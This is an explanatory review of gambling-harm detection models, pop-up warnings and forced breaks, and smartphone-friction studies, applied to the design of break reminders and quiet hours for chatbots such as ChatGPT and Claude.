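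Most operators see only part of what a player does. Someone may lose €100 on each of five sites and look like a modest gambler to all of them. The French regulator's data avoided much of this problem but left out casinos, illegal sites and betting in person. Perrot and colleagues estimate that more complete data would raise the share of problem gamblers their model found from 75% to 85%. That estimate is probably too high, because they removed people the model had misclassified if missing data could explain the error, but kept similar people it had classified correctly.

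The industry's involvement is another reason for caution, though it doesn't make a result wrong. A company can decide which researchers get its records, and outsiders often can't repeat the analysis. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 commercial or company models. Five of the studies declared direct industry funding, and twelve more declared no funding but reported industry connections. Only four shared their data. The Swedish operator LeoVegas funded Andersson and colleagues' study and employs two of its authors, though a written agreement guaranteed the researchers' academic freedom. Auer works for the company Neccton.

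Companies also advertise accuracies of 80% to more than 90%, which Ghaharian and colleagues say are nearly impossible to evaluate. If 10% of players have a problem, a program that flags nobody is 90% accurate. One of the five models in the 2026 study was 83% accurate but found only 3% of the problem gamblers.

The word "prediction" can also be misleading. Marionneau and colleagues found that most models identify harm that has already happened, and that those described as forecasting usually looked only a day or so ahead. Braverman and Shaffer's study is closer to an early warning, because it used betting from before the exclusions. But exclusion is the weaker outcome measure, so neither kind of study quite shows that a signal can catch harm before it happens.

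A model can also become outdated. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, describes work by Murch and colleagues, who had to reset their thresholds to restore the original accuracy because players' behaviour had changed within three years. Chatbots and the ways people use them change faster than games like roulette, so chatbot thresholds may need more frequent checks.

### What carries over to chatbots

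In *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) tried to turn the nine psychiatric criteria for gambling disorder into behaviours that software can count, using three months of records from 982 players. For example, they measured preoccupation partly by hours on the site, and tolerance (needing more for the same effect) partly by a rise in the number of deposits. A chatbot designer could do something similar, but the resulting signals would still need testing. The counterparts below are suggestions, and no gambling evidence supports their use as chatbot signals.

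| Gambling marker | Possible chatbot counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | None | A subscription usually costs the same however long someone chats |
| Repeated deposits in a session | Choosing to continue after several reminders in one evening | Continuing costs nothing and may be a reflex |
| Days or sessions with gambling | Days or sessions with chatbot use | Frequent use may be for work |
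| Rising deposits or bets | More use than in the person's own past | A new project can have the same effect |
| Play breaks, followed by a return | Deleting an account or setting a limit, then reversing it | People also delete accounts over privacy or cost |
| Large swings in betting | Days without use, then a very long night | Deadlines produce the same pattern |
| Late-night play | Late-night use | Shift workers keep different hours |
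| Chasing losses | Asking again until the answer brings relief | There is no loss to win back, so the likeness is loose |

Chatbot conversations have no deposits, which is a serious gap because deposits were the most consistent signal in gambling. A gambler who deposits in the middle of a session is also choosing to continue when the game would otherwise have to stop. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours may never face that choice. A break reminder creates one, so the software could record how often a person chooses to continue. Whether that count predicts harm is unknown, and the count would partly depend on how annoying the reminders were.

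Failed attempts to stop seem the most promising gambling signal to apply to chatbots. Play breaks and self-exclusions were several times as common among problem gamblers as among other players, and some people in the Reddit studies of chatbot use described repeatedly quitting and relapsing. A chatbot company could look for users who set a daily limit and keep raising it, or who close their account and return within days. But it shouldn't treat setting a limit as suspicious in itself, because people would have a good reason to avoid a safety tool if using it led to more interruptions.

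Milton and colleagues found that frequent chatbot use went with self-described dependence, but gambling frequency did not show the same pattern. The number of gambling days hardly differed between the groups in the 2026 study, and problem gamblers played on fewer days in the 2022 study. People who are trying to stop may use a product less often but more intensely, so a designer who measures only how often users return could mistake a week of forced abstinence for recovery.

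The gambling studies offer little evidence that late-night use is a sign of addiction, but a designer who wants to prevent lost sleep doesn't need that evidence to use it as a trigger.

If the Australian result on thirty days of records also holds for chatbots, a company could improve privacy by deleting older usage data without losing much accuracy. The company should test this first, because emotional dependence may grow more slowly than a gambling problem.

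The accuracy figures don't apply to chatbots, because harm is probably much rarer among chatbot users than among the gamblers in these studies. If a chatbot trigger had the French model's sensitivity and specificity, and 0.15% of users were affected (OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment), only about one interruption in 190 would reach an affected user. The rankings of signals may not apply either. If different signals predict harm in casino players and sports bettors, the same is probably true of people with a simulated partner and people debugging code.

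Asking people directly may be more useful than any of the borrowed markers. One question about satisfaction improved the Australian model far more than five additional months of records did. Part of that gain may arise because people who feel bad about their gambling are likely to give negative answers to both the satisfaction question and the problem gambling questionnaire. Even so, a chatbot could ask users every few weeks how satisfied they are with the way they use it, and combine the answer with their recent pattern of use to decide whether to offer a check-in.

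## Whether pop-up messages and breaks changed gambling

A good trigger achieves little if people close the message and carry on. Gambling researchers have spent about two decades testing whether interruptions change how people gamble, mostly with dismissible pop-ups that appear during a game. They have also studied forced breaks, because some gambling sites lock players out for a while.

### The average effect of pop-ups

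Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021) pooled 18 studies in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*. They found that the messages made gambling behaviour safer, with an effect size of g = 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.746). The effect on thoughts, such as false beliefs about winning, was g = 0.413.

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.505 is therefore about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. If gambling in both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen player who saw the messages would gamble less than one who didn't about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

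This average combines very different results. Bjørseth and colleagues estimate that about 82% of the variation between the behavioural results came from real differences in effect rather than chance. The studies measured different things, including the number of bets, the money spent, and whether players stuck to a limit they had set. Reminding someone of their own limit is easier to justify than telling them to stop, and it may work better. The largest effects mostly came from messages about the player's own limit or spending, while some general messages about how chance works had no effect.

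The comparison group saw no pop-up in nine studies and a different pop-up in seven, so the average mixes the effect of the interruption with the effect of the words. Fourteen studies took place entirely in laboratories, and seven used university students. Only two followed people up, one for a week and the other for two weeks.

A large g can also describe a very small change in practice. On one real gambling site, 45 of 4,205 long sessions ended when a pop-up appeared, and the other 99% continued. Before the site introduced the pop-up, 5 of 4,220 ended at the same point. The odds of stopping were therefore about nine times as high with the pop-up. The usual conversion (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by 1.81) turns this into an effect size of about 1.2, more than twice the pooled average.

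### A message after 1,000 slot games

That pop-up appeared after someone had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. It read, "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) tried to improve the message by adding that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise during a session, and that taking a break often helps.

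The study compared two random samples of 800,000 sessions, one from the three months before the change and one from the three months after. About 1.4% of the sessions in each sample reached 1,000 games. Of those sessions, 75 out of 11,232 (0.67%) ended immediately with the plain message, compared with 169 out of 11,878 (about 1.4%) with the new one. Better wording doubled the share that ended, but this was one extra stop for roughly every 130 messages.

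The players had to press a button to continue, so they can't have missed the pop-up altogether. The study was not randomized, and something else might have changed between the two periods. But sessions ended unusually often at exactly 1,000 games and not at 999 or 1,001, which is hard to explain without the message. The new version had several changes, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Most players who stopped after a message had ignored it in at least one other session. This was true of 59 of the 71 who stopped after the plain message and 98 of the 139 who stopped after the new one. A company that counted how many users had ever obeyed a reminder would therefore overestimate its effect.

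Showing pop-up messages earlier might not help much. Auer and Griffiths describe one study in which a message after 60 minutes shortened play more than messages after 15, 30 or 45 minutes. In another, players were no more likely to stop after a message at 30 minutes than after one at 60 minutes.

### A trial with gamblers' own money

*Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial. Participants came to a hospital in Nantes and gambled on their favourite website for up to three hours, using their own accounts and money. Four pop-ups interrupted them. One group saw information, such as "Play only with the money you can lose", another saw self-appraisal questions, such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?", and the control group saw blank pop-ups.

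The researchers analysed data from 58 people, who bet on sports or horses or played poker. Compared with blank pop-ups, neither information nor self-appraisal questions significantly changed the time or money they spent during the session. The average amounts bet were €5 with information, €13 with blank pop-ups and €21 with self-appraisal questions, but individual amounts varied so much that the differences from blank pop-ups could be chance. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect. It also couldn't show whether the interruption itself helped, because all three groups had to close a pop-up.

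Fifteen days later, sports and horse bettors who had seen the self-appraisal questions had spent less time gambling than those in the control group. At-risk gamblers who had read the information believed less strongly that they could control the outcome of a game. Both results came from subgroups of a small sample, and the study tested many outcomes, so they are better treated as ideas to test in another trial than as evidence of a lasting effect.

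People kept the written messages on screen for about seven to nine seconds on average. In the self-appraisal group, 77% could later recall one message correctly, compared with 35% in the information group. But 83% of the people who saw written messages said they had little or no effect, and 54% found them disturbing. Among at-risk gamblers, these figures were 94% and 69%. Some said the pop-ups reminded them of advertisements. For ethical reasons, the trial excluded people with the most severe gambling problems, so it didn't test their reactions.

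### Information, self-appraisal and personal feedback

McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, reviewed 86 studies of safety features, 41 of them on pop-ups. Twenty of the pop-up studies suggested a benefit, seven found none and 14 had mixed results. The reviewers think the evidence is better for questions that ask gamblers to assess their own play than for messages that correct false beliefs, and suspect that the questions work partly by briefly pausing the game.

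Information has also worked in some experiments. The review describes two in which people who read reminders about the role of chance lost less money and made fewer bets than people who read trivia or saw no pop-up. Such reminders can correct a specific false belief that gamblers often have, but a chatbot user who stays up too late may already know what time it is, so a message giving the time may not help in the same way.

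*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes an experiment with simulated roulette in which messages about players' own spending reduced it more than general warnings did. In another experiment, a quiz about spending helped players estimate how much they had spent but didn't reduce their spending. A chatbot reminder that shows how long a user has been chatting might similarly correct their sense of time without persuading them to stop.

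Some messages have had unwanted effects. In a small laboratory study by Harris and Parke, summarized by Riley and colleagues, players saw self-appraisal messages during winning and losing streaks. After the message, they bet more slowly when losing, but their average stake rose during both kinds of streak. Measuring only betting speed would have made the messages look successful. The pause may have given players time to decide on a bigger bet. But the study compared the same people before and after the message, with no separate control group, so stakes might have risen without it.

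The timing of a warning also seems to matter. In an experiment by Ginley and colleagues, also in the review, players who received warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but warnings during losses didn't reduce spins. Someone who is losing may want to win the money back, and a warning doesn't remove that reason to continue. A chatbot user who still hasn't received a reassuring answer may have a similar reason to ignore a reminder.

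### Forced breaks in Norway

The best evidence on forced breaks comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company. Its website already locked players out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. For five weeks in spring 2020, researchers randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or fifteen minutes. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) analysed 156,989 breaks among 21,129 players. The table shows how much longer players stayed away after the break ended.

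| Forced break | Median further pause | Longest quarter of further pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes or more |
| 90 seconds, with logout button | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes or more |
| 5 minutes, with logout button | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes or more |
| 15 minutes, with logout button | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes or more |

After a 90-second break, half the returns to gambling came within about half a minute. The fifteen-minute break had a larger effect, which continued after the lockout ended, but the typical player was gambling again about 21 minutes after the interruption.

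Once they returned, players bet about as much after a long break as after a short one. In every group, the median amount bet in the next hour was roughly 20% lower than in the hour before the break. This doesn't show that the breaks reduced betting, because people often gamble less after an unusually intense hour anyway, and the trial had no group without a break for comparison.

Some players also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day, but this didn't significantly lengthen their pauses. Adding a logout button lengthened pauses by an estimated 24%. Players who saw no countdown also stayed away longer, but some may have waited only because they didn't know they could already play again.

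### What players did during the breaks

*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) studied 124,142 breaks from the same experiment, among players who had also had at least one break before the experiment began. The researchers had records of what players did during 84% of these breaks.

Players who waited out the break came back soonest. Those who opened the company's responsible gambling page stayed away longer, and those who closed the browser stayed away longer still. In most groups that had a logout button, players who used it stayed away the longest. More players logged out when the break was longer. Some of those who logged out had probably already decided to stop, so logging out may have reflected that decision rather than caused the longer absence.

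The researchers separated "hurried" players, who had usually returned quickly before the experiment, from "unhurried" ones. A fifteen-minute break increased the further pause by 1,863% among hurried players and 966% among unhurried ones. The hurried players' median pause had been only about ten seconds, so the larger percentage increase brought it to just over three minutes. The unhurried players' pause rose from about 84 seconds to roughly a quarter of an hour.

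The effect mostly disappeared when the experiment ended and everyone returned to 90-second breaks. Only players who had experienced more than nine fifteen-minute breaks still took significantly longer pauses than before. Their pauses were 66% longer for hurried players and 60% longer for unhurried ones, which would add about seven seconds and 50 seconds to their usual starting points. About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet afterwards, so the longer breaks didn't drive people away from the site.

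### An hour's break after ten deposits

*The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) examined a much longer break with a different trigger. In August 2021, the online casino company Skillonnet began locking British players out for 60 minutes when they made a tenth deposit in one day. Frequent deposits were the most consistent signal in the studies that tried to predict gambling problems, so this rule probably reached more people with such problems than an hourly timer would.

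Auer and Griffiths compared the 27 days before the change with 27 days after it.

| Behaviour after the tenth deposit | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited again that day | 73% | 32% |
| Bet again that day | 99.9% | 55% |
| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |

The same-day effect is far larger than any in the pop-up studies, but part of it is automatic. Someone who made a tenth deposit at 11:30 p.m. couldn't gamble again until 12:30 a.m., so they appear in the table as having stopped for the day. Any betting after that would count toward the next day, which may help explain the small rise in next-day betting. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial.

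About three weeks later, players' deposits and bets were no different from those in the earlier period. The break seems to have worked well for ending a bad evening, but not for changing someone's gambling over the following weeks.

### Can a break make people want to continue?

A forced break could also increase the desire to play. In a laboratory study that Hopfgartner and colleagues describe in both papers, 141 students played simulated blackjack for fifteen minutes. Those who had to stop for three minutes reported more craving than those who had no break, and those who had to stop for eight reported even more. The students may have wanted to continue because the break interrupted something unfinished and left them with nothing else to do.

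An earlier study of Norwegian gambling machines found that people spent more in the 24 hours after a 90-second break than similar players who had no break. But the comparison players had chosen to stop just before the hour was up, so they were probably less eager to continue. The randomized experiment avoided this problem and found that longer breaks were not followed by larger bets. This result gives some reassurance about gambling, but it can't show how a lonely person would feel if a companion chatbot suddenly became unavailable for fifteen minutes.

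Another option is to slow the activity down. Riley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,002 online gamblers played either normal or slower roulette. The slower group bet less money but spent more time playing. That is a success for a gambling company trying to reduce players' losses, but a chatbot maker who slowed down replies to protect users' sleep might keep them up even later.

### Limits, letters and phone calls

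Pop-ups can also encourage people to set a limit for themselves. In a randomized trial that McAuliffe and colleagues consider arguably the best-designed study in their review, some Finnish online gamblers received a prompt to consider a deposit limit. The prompt greatly increased the number who set one, but it didn't reduce their losses, deposits or the number of days they gambled over the next 90 days.

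Messages sent outside the game have also had weak results. Riley and colleagues describe a study of about 25,000 customers of Australian betting sites, in which 0.71% of those who received a message set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't. People who set a limit then gambled less than those who didn't, but they may already have been planning to cut down. The Finnish trial avoids this problem because it compared everyone who received the prompt with everyone who didn't. A chatbot company that wants to show the value of its reminder settings should make the same comparison, not just count how many people switch them on.

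Personal contact had more lasting results in another study that Riley and colleagues describe. Researchers randomly selected customers from the top 5% of spenders at a Norwegian gambling company and gave them feedback on their gambling by telephone, by letter, or not at all. Those who received feedback reduced their gambling more than the others over both three months and a year. In a later analysis, heavy lottery players responded better to letters, while heavy casino and sports gamblers responded better to calls.

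These results don't show that a pop-up would work, since a phone call is longer, more personal and harder to ignore. The calls also took place outside gambling sessions, when people may have been more willing to think about their habits. This gives some support for sending chatbot check-ins between conversations, particularly when the concern is a pattern that has developed over weeks. But phoning users would be impractical for a company whose software had flagged tens of thousands of them by mistake.

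### How far to trust the published results

McAuliffe and colleagues also estimated how many of the published findings would hold up if researchers repeated the studies. They used a z-curve, a method based on how far the significant results lie above the threshold for significance. If many results barely pass the threshold, researchers may have left weaker results unpublished or tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

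In the reviewers' main analysis, 64% of the studies' principal tests gave a significant result in the expected direction. Using a z-curve, they estimated that only 31% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would do so. If others repeated the significant studies exactly, about 65% would give a significant result again. Exact repetition is rarely possible, though, and the reviewers expect the true success rate to be closer to 31%.

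These estimates are very uncertain. The interval around the 31% runs from 5% to 75%, so the main analysis doesn't prove that unfavourable results are missing. The reviewers repeated the analysis in 12 other ways, and four of the 13 versions gave statistically significant evidence of publication bias. The results for pop-up studies alone were similar to those for the whole collection. Bjørseth and colleagues used a different method and found no sign that bias had inflated their average.

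The studies' methods are a clearer reason for caution. Only six of the 86 mentioned a preregistered plan, and only six reported calculating beforehand how many participants they needed. The median sample was 136 people. Auer also co-wrote nearly all the large field studies described above, so having an independent team repeat them would be valuable.

A newer trial aims to be more realistic than earlier laboratory studies. In its 2025 protocol, *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*, 80 people gamble in a replica bar, believing they are risking their own money. Half receive pop-ups on a fixed schedule, and half receive none. This design can test whether the interruption and its message have an effect in combination, which the French trial could not do.

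### How long a dismissible prompt works

A pop-up message that players can close immediately changes what a few of them do next. On real gambling sites, about 1 in 100 long sessions ended at the message, and most players who stopped once continued past it another time. None of the studies above shows that a pop-up urging people to stop or reflect reliably affects their gambling after the session. The few studies that followed players afterwards did so for about two weeks at most, so a small lasting benefit is possible, but designers have no good reason to assume one.

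The exact stopping rate may not apply to chatbots. Users might find it easier to leave because they have no money to win back, or they might be more reluctant to leave in the middle of a personal conversation. Many would probably finish the exchange first, so a company should count how many stop within, say, fifteen minutes of a reminder and compare that rate with the rate among similar users who saw no reminder.

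The gambling rate gives a sense of scale for chatbots. If 2.3% of reminders reach someone who is being harmed, as in the earlier false-alarm calculation, and 1.4% of those people stop, then only about one reminder in 3,100 would end a session for someone being harmed. Even if chatbot users stopped ten times as often, it would be one in 310.

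## What users do with reminders on phones, social media and chatbots

On gambling sites, only about one long session in a hundred ended when a pop-up appeared. People who install an app to limit their own phone use follow its reminders far more often, but they asked to be interrupted. Most chatbot users haven't asked for reminders, so the phone results probably show only what a break reminder can achieve with willing users.

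### Reminders that people set for themselves

Wellspent is an iPhone app whose users pick the social media apps they find problematic and set how many minutes of continuous use should trigger a full-screen reminder. They also choose the reminder's tone, how often it repeats, and something to do instead. They can dismiss any reminder and keep using the app.

In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) tested an app's reminders in a three-week randomized trial with 70 people. Half received the reminders in the second week and could keep or drop them in the third. The other half used their phones as usual. The table shows average minutes per day on each person's most problematic app.

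| Group | Week 1, no reminders | Week 2, reminders | Week 3, reminders optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellspent | 77 | 54 | 46 |
| No intervention | 59 | 59 | 63 |

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the reduction at about 29 minutes a day. But only 45 people supplied these figures, and the Wellspent group's use was higher at the start, so it might have fallen somewhat anyway.

People left the social media app within a minute of 33% of the reminders. This rate is less impressive than it looks beside the 1% from gambling, because someone who sees a reminder every few minutes will sometimes stop just after one by coincidence. The app showed 19,522 reminders in the second week, or about 80 per person per day. The comparison of daily minutes is better evidence because it includes a group without reminders.

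The trial found less evidence of benefits beyond reduced use. Scores on a six-question scale of problematic social media use did not fall significantly more with the app than without it, although answers to a single question about problematic smartphone use did improve. Mertens and colleagues also report that an earlier analysis of the same trial found no overall effect on wellbeing, mood or stress. Only people who started with more problematic phone use reported less stress.

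By the third week, 18 of the 70 participants (26%) had dropped out. At least one author was affiliated with the app's maker, which also gave participants a free year of its premium version, so an independent replication would be useful.

An older app, *MyTime*, also let people choose which activities to limit. In a two-week test with 23 smartphone users, it reduced the time they spent on the activities they chose. A chatbot could similarly let someone limit late-night conversations with a companion character without limiting help with homework.

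### A pop-up compared with gradual friction

In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for their participants at fifteen minutes of scrolling through short videos without a break. Their Android app then triggered one of three interventions at random. One was a pop-up that suggested a break and had a "Dismiss" button. The other two, dark spots covering the screen and phone vibrations, grew stronger over three and a half minutes. The seven-day study analysed data from 104 people in the United States and Britain.

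| Intervention | Median time until scrolling stopped | Started another long scroll within five minutes | Median break before the next long scroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 12.5% | 4.3 hours |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 14.4% | 3.2 hours |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds | 14.2% | 3.3 hours |

The pop-up stopped people fastest, but the study had no group without an intervention, so it can't show how many would have stopped anyway. The payments may also have favoured the pop-up. Participants earned £0.50 for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only after they stopped scrolling. The pop-up clearly signalled that they could now earn the money, whereas they might not have noticed the first few spots.

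The figures on breaks also miss short returns to scrolling. The app recorded only scrolls that lasted at least fifteen minutes, so someone who closed TikTok, reopened it a minute later and scrolled for ten minutes would not appear as having returned.

Participants who stopped soon after the pop-up rated it well. Ratings peaked among those who stopped after about fifteen seconds and were lower among those who took longer. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that simple reminders mainly work for people who are already inclined to stop, which would explain why most gamblers ignored theirs.

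In this study, impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, even though they could dismiss it. The type of intervention made little difference for people who were not impulsive. The researchers think that impulsive users may need a clear signal, and that the gradual versions were too subtle for them. This result is a reason for chatbot makers to make reminders easy to notice, even if they worry about nagging.

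### Delays, tasks and lockouts

When someone tries to open an app such as Instagram, the app one sec shows an animation, six seconds long by default, and then asks whether they want to continue. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed 1.3 million of these interruptions among 1,039 existing users. People backed out 33% of the time.

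Users might back out because of the wait, because a message makes them think, or because the screen gives them the option. Haliburton and colleagues describe an earlier study by Grüning and others that tested these explanations separately. In its online experiment, 500 people decided whether to watch short video clips. The option to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

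For chatbots, this suggests that the buttons on a reminder may matter more than its wording. A designer who words a reminder carefully but offers only an "OK" button may have neglected the more useful part. However, the result comes from a decision about whether to start something, and leaving a conversation halfway through may be harder.

Some designs replace the wait with a task. Haliburton and colleagues mention one that reduced screen time by making people type random digits, and another that made them turn a hand crank to see social media content. Gentler designs ask a question. People who had to state their purpose before opening Facebook spent less time there per day and visited less often. In another study, people used their phones less when a prompt asked what they planned to do afterwards. A chatbot check-in could similarly ask, "What would you like to do after this chat?" This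 directs users' attention to their plans without suggesting that they have a problem.

Changing how a screen looks can also make a device less attractive without interrupting the user. *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (2023), a field experiment with 112 people, compared turning the screen grey with setting time limits and with only monitoring use. The grey screen reduced screen time immediately. It would probably reduce chatbot use less, because a chatbot is already mostly black text on a white background.

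*Before You Scroll Again* cites a systematic review that found strict lockouts outperform notifications but often frustrate users. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this frustration to reactance, the urge to resist a restriction that threatens one's freedom. They cite studies in which people dismissed timers, disabled reminders or gave up lockout apps because they felt too controlled. They also cite a workplace study in which blocking distractions helped people with low self-control focus but stressed people with high self-control.

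Drop-out can reverse a comparison between lockouts and reminders. Suppose a lockout halves use among people who keep it, but 60% remove it and go back to their old habits. The average reduction across everyone who started is 20%. If a reminder reduces use by only a quarter but 90% of people keep it, the average reduction is 22.5%. A study that analysed only the people who stayed would find that the lockout reduced use by twice as much as the reminder.

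A chatbot company could prevent users from removing a lockout, but not from opening a competitor's chatbot. A light restriction may therefore be the best compromise. Haliburton and colleagues report that light restrictions best balanced effectiveness with users' experience in a test of GoalKeeper, an app that blocked phone use with varying strictness.

Research is still limited. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies, found only six that used nudges, five that used friction and four that blocked or removed something.

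### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. A user may be surprised by the first break reminder but dismiss the fiftieth without noticing it, because tapping the button has become automatic.

In the one sec records, the share of app openings that people abandoned fell over the months, steeply at first and then more slowly. One user wrote that after a couple of months the wait was "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram" and stopped them less than before.

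But people also tried to open the apps less often, whereas habituation alone would have had the opposite effect. Another user said they had at first opened apps mindlessly and backed out, but now usually continued because they had a reason to be there. A fall in the success rate can therefore mean either that the reminder has stopped working or that it has worked so well that only deliberate visits remain.

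An invented example shows how to tell the difference. In her first week, Anna tries to open Instagram 20 times a day and backs out 8 times, leaving 12 visits. Three months later she tries 10 times a day and backs out twice, leaving 8 visits. Ben starts with the same figures, but after three months he still tries 20 times a day and backs out 4 times, leaving 16 visits. The share of attempts they back out of has fallen from 40% to 20% for both, but Anna's visits are down by a third and Ben's are up by a third. A company therefore has to look at total use as well as how often people back out.

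The average one sec user was more like Anna, at least in making fewer attempts. However, Haliburton and colleagues recruited people who were still using the app, and anyone who had stopped noticing it might already have deleted it. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the app.

Time away from one sec seemed to restore some of the effect. About 27% of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records, which the researchers treated as a break from the app, and these breaks lasted nine days on average. Attempts to open target apps rose in the hours before a break and fell quickly after users returned. Users were also most likely to back out soon after returning and became less likely to over time, much as they had after first installing the app. This fits habituation, since a response that has worn off often recovers after a rest. It also fits a simpler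 explanation, that people come back determined to use their target apps less.

Haliburton and colleagues describe a study of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool meant to reduce time spent online. Users expected to go back to stricter settings after giving them up, but the results cast doubt on whether people do. A chatbot user who switches off reminders during a busy week may likewise never switch them back on.

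The Wellspent trial found no weakening in the effect of reminders, since people stopped after 33% of them in one week and 34% in the next. But two weeks is a short time, and only people who wanted to keep the app were still using it in the second week. The seven-day scrolling study is also inconclusive, because the typical participant saw each intervention only three times.

The phone and gambling studies don't show how quickly a chatbot reminder would lose its effect. Most users would rarely see a reminder that appears every three hours, so they would have little chance to get used to it, but a heavy user might see several a day. Habituation would then be worst among the people who most need the reminder.

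### Better timing

If people get used to reminders, a company could show fewer of them and choose the moments more carefully. *Time2Stop* (2024) used machine learning to do this for phones. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the system used data on phone use, physical activity, time of day, location and social setting, and its interventions were 33% more accurate than non-adaptive ones. They also describe a system that wrote personalized pop-ups based on whether the user was bored, stressed or continuing out of inertia. Taking the user's state into account raised acceptance by up to 22.5%.

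Higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean that people stop. In an earlier study by Meinhardt and others, sleepy people were more likely to accept an intervention but less likely to act on it. This is discouraging for bedtime reminders, because a user who is still typing at midnight might agree that she should go to bed and then send another message.

That study also found that people stopped sooner when they were at home and in a low mood. In *Can't Stop*, however, mood, stress, sleepiness and location had little influence on which intervention worked best. Designers therefore have some reason to time reminders carefully, but little reason yet to build a different reminder for every mood.

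Another approach is to compare people's behaviour with their own plans. Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, define phone use as problematic when someone intends to stop but continues. For at least two weeks, they asked 37 Android users about their intentions and recorded what the users then did. They also explored whether software could predict these cases as they happened, but did not test an intervention.

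This definition suits chatbots because nobody has to decide how much conversation is too much. An hour-long chat overruns the plan of a user who meant to stay ten minutes, but not that of someone who set aside the whole evening. However, the chatbot would have to ask users about their plans, and they would soon start dismissing the question if it appeared at the start of every chat. It would be less tiresome to ask only late at night, or to ask only users who have said they want to cut down.

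### ChatGPT's and Claude's reminders

OpenAI decides how long a ChatGPT session must last before a break reminder appears, and its August 2025 announcement did not give the number of minutes. Claude users choose this length themselves, as Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains.

| Feature | What triggers it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | A "long session" | Press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful" |
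| Claude break reminder | A daily total that the user has chosen | Stop, snooze the reminder, or dismiss it |
| Claude quiet hours | Opening Claude at a time that the user has set aside | Continue or come back later |
| Claude reflection dashboard | The user opens it in the settings | Review past use and discuss questions about it |

OpenAI's message reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" It is short and makes no claim about the user's health, but neither button clearly ends the conversation. A user who presses "This was helpful" could mean that they want to stop, or that they found the chat or the reminder helpful. Since the option to back out had the strongest effect in the one sec experiment, OpenAI could test a button that says "Stop for now". The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, so the current version may differ.

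Claude's reminder counts total time per day across the web, desktop and mobile versions, so it can also reach people who make many short visits. Counting this way avoids arguments about when one session ends and another begins.

Quiet hours are better suited to protecting sleep because they depend on the time of day. Anthropic says the reminder appears when someone opens Claude during those hours. A person who starts chatting at ten and is still going when quiet hours begin at eleven might not see it, though she is the person it should reach. She would also need to have set the hours in advance, on the web or in the desktop app.

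The reflection dashboard does not interrupt anyone, because users see it only if they open its page. They also need to have Claude's memory feature on. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a summary of what topics and tasks someone has used Claude for, and at what times of day, over the past one to twelve months. At its launch in July, the dashboard did not show how much time people had spent, but Anthropic said it would add this soon. To address loss of skill, the dashboard also occasionally shows a question about what the user would like to keep doing themselves, even if Claude could do it faster.

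Neither company's announcement includes data on whether these features change what people do. Anthropic worked with specialists at the MIT Media Lab, Boston Children's Hospital and the Family Online Safety Institute, which is reassuring about the care taken in the design but doesn't show what effects the features have.

OpenAI has said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people do what they came to do, not by how long they spend. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Someone who follows every reminder but comes back each evening because they can't cope alone would count as a success by how often they return. A company would need to ask such users how they are doing to learn whether its reminders help.

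### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some laws require chatbots to periodically remind users that they are not talking to a human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the reasoning is that people will be less likely to become emotionally dependent if they remember that the chatbot cannot feel human emotion. The article presents an opinion paper in which the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that this reasoning is mistaken.

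Some researchers argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human, and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell others at school. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen the attachment the reminder was meant to weaken.

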